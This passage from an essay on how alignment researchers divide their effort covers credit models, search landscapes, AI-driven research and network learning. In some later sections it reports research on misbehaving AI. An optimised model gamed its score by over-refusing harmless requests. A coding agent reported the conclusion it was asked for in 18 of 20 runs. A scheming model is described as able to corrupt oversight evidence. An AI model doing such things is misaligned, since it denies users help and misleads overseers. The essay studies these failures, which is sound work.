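If A's constant is also higher, at 1,000, then A is far from saturated. Even with all 600 people on A, the next person would add about 0.027 percentage points, while the first person on B would add 0.01. The 12 people who now work on B should therefore all work on A.

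The share of researchers is 2% in every case, so a small share proves nothing without an estimate of returns. In alignment, people who want more formal work need to argue that the big experimental agendas are close to saturated, or at least that adding people would quickly advance formal work. Barak's view that alignment needs many more rounds of experiments implies that another experimenter still adds a good deal, which is closer to the last case.

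### Working for credit

Research communities have no planner, so Kitcher asked what would happen if scientists cared only about winning a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. When n people work on an approach and it succeeds with probability p(n), each person's chance of the prize is therefore p(n)/n. People switch approaches until this chance is the same for both.

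In the first case, with 12 people on B, each has a 0.75% chance of the prize, against 0.085% for each person on A. People will leave A until about 173 are on B. That is 61 more than is best, because the last to arrive add almost nothing to B's chance of success but still get an equal share of the credit. This overcrowding lowers the field's chance of success by only about 0.2 percentage points. The field does far better here with selfish researchers than with high-minded ones who all choose the approach most likely to be right.

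So credit-seeking alone does not necessarily make researchers crowd onto the favourite. It can with other success functions, as the table shows for the invented field. The ceilings stay at 50% and 20% throughout.

| A's constant | B's constant | Best number on B | Number on B with equal credit | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 112 | 173 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 254 | 140 | 2.3 |
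| 100 | 2,000 | 199 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors arise because researchers who share credit equally choose an approach by its average return, while the community needs them to choose by marginal return. When B responds quickly, its average return is high and it attracts too many people. When the two approaches respond at the same speed, the favourite attracts too many.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competition also draws too many researchers to the favourite when they choose between problems. Its analysis starts with two researchers and two problems, one more valuable than the other. One researcher solves a problem with probability p, and two solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. A planner would put both on the valuable problem only if the second researcher's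 contribution, q − p, were worth more there than p on the other problem. Competing researchers instead compare p with half of q, each one's chance of being the one to solve a problem they both work on, and this is larger than q − p. If p is 40% and q is 60%, a planner would send both to the valuable problem only if it were worth at least twice as much as the other, but competition sends both once it is worth a third more. Alignment agendas often address different problems, so this result may fit them better than Kitcher's.

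Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the priority rule, science's actual custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens assumes that an approach's members share its credit according to what they contributed. In the invented field, this would remove the overcrowding on B, since someone who adds nothing would earn nothing. The priority rule makes a further difference when both approaches might succeed. Suppose they succeed independently and are equally likely to come first. The best number of researchers on B then falls from 112 to about 104, since B's success is worth little if A has already solved the problem. Crediting people for their contribution to their own approach, whether or not it came first, would still put 112 on B. The priority rule would put about 109 there, which is closer to the best number.

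Small approaches have another difficulty if they need a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers S-shaped success functions, in which the first few people achieve very little. Suppose B's chance of success follows such a curve and reaches its 20% ceiling with 100 people, so that pB = 0.2(3x² − 2x³) with x = b/100, and everyone starts on A. Each person on A has a 0.083% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 0.006% chance, so nobody moves. Sixteen people who moved together would each have a 0.086% chance, and others would then gain by following them. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors help science overcome this problem when they can take a whole team with them. If agent foundations, with its handful of full-time staff, has a curve like this, a funder who adds one theorist at a time will see no return and may wrongly conclude that none is possible.

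All of these results depend on researchers earning credit for solving the problem. Alignment researchers mostly earn credit through papers, citations and jobs, long before anyone knows whether their approach works. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, models researchers who try to maximise their citations, and finds that they put too much effort into popular topics. Competition for a final prize tends to spread researchers out because a crowd has to share it, but a popular topic also has more people to cite each paper. This early credit is probably more important in alignment at present than credit for solving the problem.

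Credit may also depend on who makes a discovery. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated 100 scientists who hear of discoveries through their contacts, so when two people make the same discovery, the better-connected one usually gets the credit. The simulation started with the best division of scientists, 70 on one research programme and 30 on the other. New scientists then chose a programme partly by how often people from their own social group had recently received credit in it, and the community soon drifted well away from the best division. Theorists who publish on alignment forums could face a similar disadvantage if researchers at the big conferences rarely read their work, but nobody seems to have measured this.

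### When nobody knows the success functions

These calculations assume that everyone knows both success functions and how many people are on each approach. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects, one harder than the other, and let each scientist see only colleagues within a certain distance. At a range of about 24 units, where everyone could see everyone, the scientists divided much as Strevens predicted, with a majority on the harder project. At 12 units the majority was on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few of the people on the easier project overestimates how much one more would add.

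In another test, the scientists could all see each other but disagreed about how easy the projects were, with beliefs that were right on average. This put up to 7% of them on the wrong project, or nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. In the field of 500, the error was always towards the easier project, but with only 50 scientists, about 17% were wrongly on the harder one. The results are a good reason not to trust that individual choices will add up to a good split, though they do not show that ignorance generally favours popular work. Alignment researchers have poor information about both what others are working on and how hard the projects are, since even the size of some agendas is close to unknown.

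Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that success functions are objective. They argue that a project's assumptions are either sound or not, so a 20% chance of success can only be a bet, and informed people will bet differently. This seems right, but people who have to allocate money make such bets anyway. In the invented field, moving 100 people from A to B adds 10.7 percentage points in the first of the original three cases, adds 0.7 in the second, and subtracts 2.0 in the third. A funder who thought the third case five times as likely as the first would still gain slightly on average by moving them.

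That conclusion depends on B's ceiling of 20%, which critics of formal methods would dispute. With a ceiling of 1%, the move would add only 0.3 points in the first case and subtract 2.9 in the third. It may therefore be most useful to settle whether formal work could succeed at all before arguing about how many people it needs.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers a default for people with no estimate of the returns to each approach. In fields made up of many dissimilar problems, returns should grow with the logarithm of the resources, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. With n people on an approach, the marginal return is then proportional to 1/n, and the best number of people on each approach is proportional to the value of doubling it. A split of 588 to 12 would be right if doubling A were worth 49 times as much as doubling B. Expressing the current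 split as this ratio gives people a specific claim to agree or disagree with. The rule suits a broad agenda such as interpretability better than a search for one theorem, which may produce nothing until it is finished.

Data may not settle the matter either. According to a case study on the teaching site Calling Bullshit, officials at the US National Institutes of Health fitted a curve to investigators' funding and research impact, saw diminishing returns, and proposed a cap on grants to any one person. The case study says the way they plotted the data led them to draw incorrect conclusions about those returns. Alignment has far less data than medical research and no agreed measure of impact.

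### Approaches that work together

Kitcher assumed that at most one method could succeed, to keep the algebra simple. That assumption did not hold in the discovery of DNA's structure, which the story of the molecule resembles. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that Watson and Crick built their model using constraints from Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data.

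How far this changes the answer depends on whether success needs one approach or both. If either is enough and they succeed independently, some of B's successes are redundant, so moving from 12 people on B to the best number adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of success, half as much as before. If success needs both, the best number on B rises to about 127, and moving from 12 to that number more than doubles the chance of success, from 4.5% to 9.9%. The UK AI Security Institute's plan for debate is closer to the second case, because it needs both a theorem about honest play and experiments showing that training has converged. When approaches depend on each other in this way, the case for staffing the smaller one is stronger than it would be if they were rivals.

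Progress elsewhere can also change a success function. General-purpose AI models have greatly reduced the human work needed for proofs, which is like lowering B's constant. A fall from 2,000 to 20 cuts the best number of people on B from 199 to 112 but makes reaching that number about ten times more valuable. If the constant fell to 1, ten people would be enough, fewer than the 12 B already has. ARIA followed much the same logic when it dropped its planned machine-learning team. Writing specifications has not become as easy, so B may now contain one task that needs hardly anyone and another that needs many more people than it has.

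### Failures that come to light late

The model sets the split only once. If A's failure became obvious early, and everyone on A could switch to B without any loss, B would still reach its 20% even though only 12 people had started there. The whole gain of about 11 percentage points comes from cases where A fails too late for anyone to switch. If this happened half the time, the gain would be about 5 points. A person who expects plenty of warning before alignment methods break down therefore has less reason to fund alternatives now than someone who expects the methods to work until AI becomes much more capable, and then to fail suddenly.

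Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer, but an alignment method might pass every available test and still fail on a stronger model. If a fifth of A's apparent successes were false in this way, the best number of people on B would rise only from 112 to 115, since A has people to spare, but the true chance of success would fall from 69.5% to about 60%. It could fall by up to another 10 points if the field stopped work on B whenever A seemed to have succeeded. So it may be most important to keep the second approach going after the first appears to work, and credit gives people little reason to do that. *Novelty versus Replicability* (Romero 2017) makes the related objection that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the reward system relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. Under the priority rule, somebody who checks a published result gets little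 credit for it.

A second model in Kitcher's paper covers rival theories and includes a loss for being wrong. If everyone works on the theory that is more likely to be true, the community gains u if it is true and loses u if it is false. If the community divides, it gains somewhat less than u when one theory overcomes its problems and the other does not, and gets zero if the contest stays unresolved. In alignment, the loss could be far larger than the gain. If it were ten times as large, relying entirely on a theory with a 90% chance of being true would have an expected value of 0.9u − 0.1 × 10u, or −0.1u. Dividing would be better, because its value in the model is never below zero. But an unresolved contest is worth zero only if everybody can wait. If companies deployed powerful AI in the meantime, having two half-finished approaches could be as bad as having one wrong one. More diversity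 in research may therefore be worth little without some way to delay deployment.

### Researchers who are not interchangeable

The model assumes that anyone can do any job equally well. Suppose instead that the 12 people on B are specialists, and that a researcher who moves there from A is only a fifth as productive as they are. In the first case, it is then best to move about 218 people instead of 100, because A can spare them and B still needs the work. The chance of success reaches 67.5%, compared with 69.5% if the recruits were fully productive. But if B responds slowly, with a constant of 2,000, only about 35 people should move, and the gain is around a hundredth of a percentage point. The need for retraining therefore somewhat reduces the gain from moving people when the case for it is strong, and leaves almost no gain when the case is weak.

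In Olszewski's model, crowding on popular topics is also likely to be milder when researchers' talents are specific to particular topics than when they are equally good at everything. A logician who would make a mediocre machine-learning engineer has a reason to stay in formal work even when it is unfashionable. Losing the few specialists a small agenda has is therefore damaging, because fashion will not attract others like them.

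Newcomers, such as people finishing AI safety fellowships, are easier to redirect than established researchers because they give up less by choosing an unusual subject. But they still need teachers. For B to grow from 12 people to 112 in the invented field, each of its specialists would have to train about eight newcomers, which would leave them less time for research.

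## Searching for good methods, with human and AI researchers

Kitcher's chemists knew from the start that they could use X-rays or build models, and only had to divide themselves between the two. Alignment researchers often don't know which methods are worth trying until somebody has tried them. Philosophers study this problem with search landscapes. Each point represents a way of doing research, such as a combination of question, technique and background theory, and its height represents how much that research would achieve. Similar approaches lie close together. Researchers know a point's height only if someone has visited it, so a whole community can settle on a low hill without knowing there is a higher one.

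### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists on a grid of 10,201 points, with two hills on a flat plain of worthless approaches. The scientists started on the plain and moved by one of three rules:

- Controls ignored everybody else and climbed when they found a slope.
- Followers looked at the eight neighbouring points and moved to one that somebody had already visited, if it was higher than their own.
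- Mavericks preferred neighbouring points that nobody had visited.

Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought part of the gain came from followers following the mavericks' trails. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

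Programming errors produced much of this result, which would otherwise support having a few people work on unfashionable alignment agendas. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that followers moved to a visited neighbour if it was at least as high as their own point, when they should have moved only if it was higher. On the plain, where every point has the same height, a lone follower therefore kept returning to its own trail, stepping back and forth between two points forever. A different error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on the plain.

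With the rules corrected, mavericks were no longer the fastest. In communities of 100, the median time to find both summits was 41 rounds for controls, 52 for followers and 54 for mavericks. Mavericks also no longer helped followers explore. A hundred followers on their own explored 23% of the hills, and when Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks, the followers' own share was 21%. The mixed community explored more in total only because it had 50 more people. A community in which everyone followed the same rule of steering away from anyone too close did better still, needing 37 rounds, although its members also had a small chance of guessing the way to the top.

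Even without the errors, the 2009 results did not support a mixture. Thoma (2015) pointed out in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that they imply everybody should be a maverick. Thoma blamed implausible modelling choices and built another landscape model, in which explorers and followers do achieve more together. This benefit disappears if scientists are too inflexible in choosing new topics and too ignorant of work that differs from their own, and it grows as they become more flexible and better informed. Pöyhönen (2016) adds in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that diversity and learning from others help only when the problems are hard enough.

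These models therefore support a narrower claim, that on hard problems a mixture of research styles can help researchers who can hear about distant work and move towards it. Avoiding what one's neighbours are doing can also help, but the models give no general reason to think that a few mavericks make everyone else more productive. Alignment is surely hard enough to meet Pöyhönen's condition, but it may not meet Thoma's, since retraining can take years and theorists often publish where experimenters do not look. Funding a few more theorists may therefore do little for the rest of the field unless other researchers read their work and can act on it.

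### When choices depend on each other

Two smooth hills are easy to climb. Real research involves many decisions, and the value of one often depends on the others. The NK landscape, which comes from evolutionary biology, represents this. A research strategy is a list of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice makes a contribution that depends on the choice itself and on K others, and the height of the strategy is the average:

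height = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

If K is zero, researchers who improve one choice at a time will eventually reach the best strategy. As K grows, the landscape gets more local peaks, which are strategies that no single change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

Two choices are enough to show this. Suppose a team is building a neural network to run a power grid. It can train the network in a way that makes proofs easier, and it can run a formal verifier on the result. With N = 2 and K = 1, the contributions might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

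| Train for provability? | Run the verifier? | First contribution | Second contribution | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A team that neither uses special training nor verifies its network is on a local peak at 0.6. Special training alone takes time and proves nothing. Giraud and colleagues found that verifying an ordinary network gives a limit too loose to use. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help will never reach 0.9.

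Copying other people doesn't reliably get researchers off a local peak. Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who changed one belief at a time, and in one version everybody copied any change that had helped its discoverer. When each belief's contribution to height was random, copying made almost no difference to how high the scientists climbed, because a change that helps one scientist may hurt another whose other beliefs differ. On a smoother landscape with N = 96 and K = 8, copying cut the average search from 995 steps to 253, but researchers seldom know in advance which kind of landscape they are on.

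### The same advice for everyone

AI tools could make copying much faster, since thousands of researchers may ask the same model what to do next. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used an NK landscape to work out when this would help. They simulated 100 research teams that each had 20 choices to make, and in the main runs the value of each choice depended on nine others. An AI system could advise on ten of the choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a drug trial.

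In each round, a team had a 10% chance of copying its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either asked the AI or changed one of the choices it had the expertise to explore. It kept a change only if the change improved its strategy, and every attempt used up the round.

The results depended on how far the problem separated into two halves, one that the AI can advise on and one that it cannot. Each choice depends on ten choices, including itself. Fazelpour and colleagues measured the share of these ten that lie in the same half as the choice. A share of 1 means that the halves are independent problems. At 0.6, four of every ten dependencies cross between the halves.

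The simplest AI told every team to copy the best team's choices in the AI's half. This helped when the share was at least 0.8 and teams used the AI at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below it made little difference at best, and with heavy use the community did worse than with no AI. The best team's data analysis might work only with that team's other assumptions, so many recommendations were useless to other teams, and each useless one used up a round of exploration. Even when the advice worked, heavy use could make the teams converge on a local peak.

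In the first tenth of the rounds, the AI produced large gains whether teams had narrow or broad expertise, but these early results were misleading. By the end, teams that could explore only five of the 20 choices had kept a small gain. Teams that could explore 15 had more to lose from converging early, and they had often fallen behind similar teams without AI.

Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by how many choices two teams differed on and for how long. This was not always bad, since on separable problems the teams lost a lot of variety but mostly converged on something better.

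Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to recommend the choices of a random team from the top tenth instead of those of the single best team. This preserved the gains on fully separable problems, even under heavy use, but did not help on non-separable ones, because teams now received a variety of unsuitable recommendations.

The second remedy was personalised advice. The AI looked at a team's whole strategy and, from the half of the choices it could advise on, named the one the team would gain most by changing. This helped on every kind of problem tested, and at low rates of use it maintained or slightly increased diversity. It worked least well on fully separable problems, where always taking the best next step led teams to the nearest local peak. Results improved when the AI could change two choices at once, and also when teams concentrated their own exploration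 on the half it could not advise on.

The simulated teams could all immediately see whether a change had improved their strategy, and the personalised AI had access to the true value of every option. Alignment researchers have neither advantage. A recommendation could improve every benchmark and still make a later model less safe, which would do far more harm than a wasted round. The simulations therefore probably understate the harm from bad advice, and the results for personalised advice are a best case. Alignment may also be one of the problems that are hard to divide into independent parts, because the best way to train a model could depend on which failure people should fear most.

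### AI agents that search for alignment methods

Alignment researchers have begun to hand the search for good methods to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it and submit the code to a monitor. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Scores went to a forum that all five agents could read.

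On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark scored zero.

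For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models behaved better in nearly all of the simulated conversations in Chen and colleagues' final test. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

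The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so the agents would be a cheap way to search even if they were somewhat worse than researchers.

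To see how widely the agents searched, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into between seven and ten families and calculated how evenly the agents used them:

evenness = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_m log₂ p_m) / log₂ m

Here m is the number of families and each p is a family's share of the methods in a moving window of 41. Evenness is 1 if the agents use all the families equally and 0 if they use only one. Averaged over the ten failures, evenness stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly. With eight families, using just under three of them equally would give 0.5. The best score reached about 0.8 of its final value in the first quarter of a run.

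The methods for some failures were much less varied than this average. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known published method. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. But on two failures, the agents switched from one kind of training to another about halfway through, when the second began to score better.

Evenness barely changed, so a loss of variety cannot explain much of the slowdown. Most searches find the easy improvements first, so progress can slow even when variety doesn't fall. Chen and colleagues call the productive part of a run its exploratory phase, but they found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did.

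Runs that forced the agents to look elsewhere give better evidence about whether they overlook good methods. In two of these runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. Their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs, so the ordinary runs had missed methods that were at least as good by that measure. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. However, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that did not. The agents probably overlook some good methods, but the loss seems modest on these tasks.

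None of this shows whether agents would neglect whole agendas, because every method was a way to retrain an existing model in half an hour. Methods that needed a year of theory, or a different kind of AI system, were not included. There is also no comparable measure of how evenly human teams would have spread over the same families of methods.

The search is also limited by the quality of the score. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version got 48 points, while the best version that Chen and colleagues accepted got 21.6. The researchers rejected the higher-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests, a shortcut they had foreseen and written a check for. A fast search will also find shortcuts that nobody foresaw.

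Larger populations of agents may need rules to keep them from pursuing the same ideas. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. Their own system has some 10,000 AI researchers, who compete for computing power through grant proposals, and its designers can set the proportion of mavericks and followers. In its first project, on training language models more cheaply, the agents converged on one technique, although the call for proposals had not named any. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared different mixtures of mavericks and followers. Doing so would be an experimental test of a question that philosophers have so far argued about using simulations.

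### Whether coding agents make research more uniform

Agents that propose similar ideas might still carry out a given study in different ways. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already answered using identical data. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each do the whole study 20 times without human help, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

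Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured how similar each pair of models was, by dividing the number of methodological choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was about 0.45 among both the human teams' models and Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. By this measure Claude Code's models were as varied as the human teams' and Codex's were clearly less varied, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe Codex as matching human diversity. Both agents were also more uniform than people in some choices, such as which countries to include. A quarter of the human teams used data from Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's.

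These results are evidence against the simplest fear, that everyone who uses an AI agent will get the same analysis. They are less reassuring about whether a whole field will stay varied. Claude Code tried about 53 models per run, but variety within a run doesn't show that different runs took different approaches. The agents also didn't choose the question. If AI makes alignment research more uniform, it may do so mainly by affecting which questions people ask.

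In the same experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then reported support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Its estimates had hardly changed, and it reached the new conclusions mostly by not stating in advance what would count as support. Codex went only from three runs to five. A laboratory could therefore run a wide variety of automated safety experiments and still get the conclusion it asked for. Setting the standard for support beforehand is a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues did something similar by freezing each agent's description of its method before there were any results.

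### Which agendas automation speeds up

An agent can search quickly if it can check which attempts are good. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which jailbreaks succeed. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with new experiments. In mathematics, people can check proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only evaluate an idea by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Conceptual research includes theories of agency, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, and plans for methods that nobody can test yet.

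*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a forum post, adds practical reasons why AI researchers would help some agendas more than others. A thousand agents can run a thousand separate experiments on AI control, but they are much less useful when a field has one central difficulty that nobody knows how to divide up, which the post says is true of most agent foundations work. Agendas that break down into tasks of a few hours will also benefit sooner than those whose smallest tasks take weeks. AI companies will probably own most of the automated researchers, so an agenda has to make sense to the people who work there. According to the post, a company would probably not give its whole automated research budget to infra-Bayesianism, a highly mathematical theory of how agents should reason, even if that were the best path.

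This division between fast and slow work differs from the one between experimental and formal work. Proof engineering is fast because machines can write proofs, and benchmark-driven training is also fast. Agent foundations and writing specifications are mostly slow.

The mix of research could then change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a field has 90 experimenters and 10 theorists, and AI makes the experimenters ten times as productive and the theorists one and a half times. Theory's share of the output falls from 10% to 1.6%, even though no one has switched from theory to experiments. If students and funders favor the work that produces results fastest, theory's share of researchers will fall too.

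Yet the best response may be to move people the other way. In one case from the last section's invented field, A was so far from saturated that nobody should work on B. If AI makes each person on A ten times as effective, A needs fewer people, and about a third of the field should move to B. The gain from moving them is small, but the direction matches Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, where teams did best by exploring what the AI could not.

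A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* says that interpretability researchers could easily seem to make progress by explaining 40 to 60% of some behaviour, when what people care about may lie in the last 1%. Carlsmith counts interpretability among the empirical work that AI could do well. These views are compatible, since a field can have plenty of experiments and still measure the wrong thing. Automating such a field would produce a lot of work that looks good but doesn't help.

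Carlsmith argues that automated empirical research can help automate conceptual work, which some worry will be left behind. People can judge a piece of research by examining it or by examining the system that produced it, and experiments can improve both methods. Automated researchers could test many forms of scalable oversight, including ones that no human has thought of. They could also study how models that behave well on checkable tasks behave on other tasks, and develop interpretability tools to detect whether a model is trying to mislead its users. If this worked, people would have better reasons to trust an AI's conceptual research even when they could not check it directly.

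Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI researchers as good as the best human ones without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The difficult conceptual work could then wait until those AI researchers existed. But Carlsmith expects that work to be needed before anyone can safely build superintelligent AI. He also admits that oversight methods may not extend very far and that a scheming model could corrupt the evidence.

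The study by Chen and colleagues supports the first step of this plan, for failures that already have good benchmarks. It does not test the second step, which is whether ways of judging research that work when the answer is known also work when it isn't. The plan also needs time. Chen and colleagues warn that the more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each experiment will take far longer than half an hour, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability. If companies use the first good automated researchers mainly to build stronger models, the conceptual work may still be unfinished when those models arrive.

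## When shared results make a field settle too early

In the landscape models, a community can miss a good method because nobody gets near it. A community can also abandon a good method after trying it, if the first results happen to be poor and everyone hears about them. Philosophers study this second problem with epistemic networks, which are models of researchers who share results along fixed links and update their beliefs.

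### Zollman's model

The standard version comes from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), which adapts a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everybody knows, and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates people can learn only by trying them. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) In each round, every researcher

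1. uses whichever method they currently think is better;
2. sees how often it succeeded;
3. shares the result with the colleagues they have links to;
4. updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

Researchers learn nothing new from using the old method. If they all go back to it, they will get no further evidence that could change their minds, even if the new method was better.

In Zollman's first example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic is down to 46%, so they all abandon the treatment for good. If the most optimistic researcher had known only about their own trial, their confidence would have fallen to about 56%,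 and they would have tried the treatment again.

Zollman then simulated small groups in which the new method was always better. In the "cycle", each researcher is linked to two neighbours. The "wheel" also links one member to everyone else, and the "complete" network links everyone to everyone. At every group size, the cycle was most likely to settle on the better method and the complete network least likely, but the complete network was much faster. Across all possible networks of six people, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman warns against reading much into the absolute rates, which depend on how much better the new method is.

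The difference comes from how far a run of bad luck spreads. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it one round later.

Medicine may have lost decades by settling too early on whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then gave up the bacterial explanation, which was a reasonable response to a large and careful study. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it.

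In Kitcher's model, researchers divide among methods to get credit, whereas in Zollman's they all use the method they think is best and stay divided for a while because they have seen different evidence.

### Ten researchers with one trial each

A small example shows what sharing does. The old method succeeds half the time and the new one 60% of the time. Ten researchers start with the same belief about the new method, a Beta(2,2) distribution, which amounts to having already seen two successes and two failures. After s successes in n trials, the estimated success rate is

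(2 + s) / (4 + n)

The estimate starts at one half, and a researcher who is exactly undecided tries the new method. Each of the ten tries it once.

If they pool their results, all ten have the same estimate, (2 + s)/14, where s is the number of successful trials. There is about a 17% chance that fewer than five trials succeed, in which case the estimate falls below one half and the whole field drops the better method after a single round.

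If nobody shares results, researchers whose one trial succeeds have an estimate of 60% and carry on, while those whose trial fails have an estimate of 40% and stop. About four in ten stop. The probability that all ten trials fail and everyone stops is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

The comparison changes if the trials continue round after round:

| | Everyone shares | Nobody shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten drop the new method after one round | 17% | 0.01% |
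| Chance that all ten eventually drop it | 27% | 1.7% |
| Average share of researchers who keep it for good | 73% | 33% |

When researchers work in isolation, someone almost certainly keeps the new, better method, but two thirds of them end up with the worse one because they don't see each other's results. Complete sharing leaves the average researcher better off but raises the risk that everyone abandons the better method. A sparse network can do better than either extreme, because a few people keep using the better method through a run of poor results and the others still learn of their later successes. Philosophers call this transient diversity, meaning that different approaches last long enough to be tested before researchers agree on one.

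### When the network stops mattering

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with more varied settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappeared. In Zollman's original simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so telling them apart was very hard. With six researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of the cycle, a sparse network, shrank to about two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and to practically nothing at 53%.

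Adding researchers had a similar effect. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle did so in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. Running more trials per round also reduced the cycle's advantage.

The ten-researcher example behaves the same way. If each person ran ten trials instead of one, the chance that the pooled field would drop the new method after the first round would fall from 17% to under 2%. With one trial each, the chance would be 0.6% if the new method worked 80% of the time and about 35% if it worked 51% of the time. So a field risks dropping a good method too early mainly when the methods have similar success rates and the evidence is scarce.

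Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that nobody should advise a real community to communicate less. More researchers or more data would bring the same improvement without the delay, and researchers with little data most need their colleagues' results. A community also cannot tell in advance whether sparse links would help, because that depends on how much better one method is than the other, which is what it is trying to find out. Other changes to the model can reverse the result. The cycle did better than the complete network when researchers spent 5% of their time on the method they thought was worse, but the complete network did better when they spent 35%.

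Economists have reached a similar view. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that a denser network can help or hurt even ideally rational learners, depending on the kind of information they receive. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Zollman (2025) notes that experimenters might rearrange the links among five or ten people in a laboratory, but that doing so for thousands would be very difficult.

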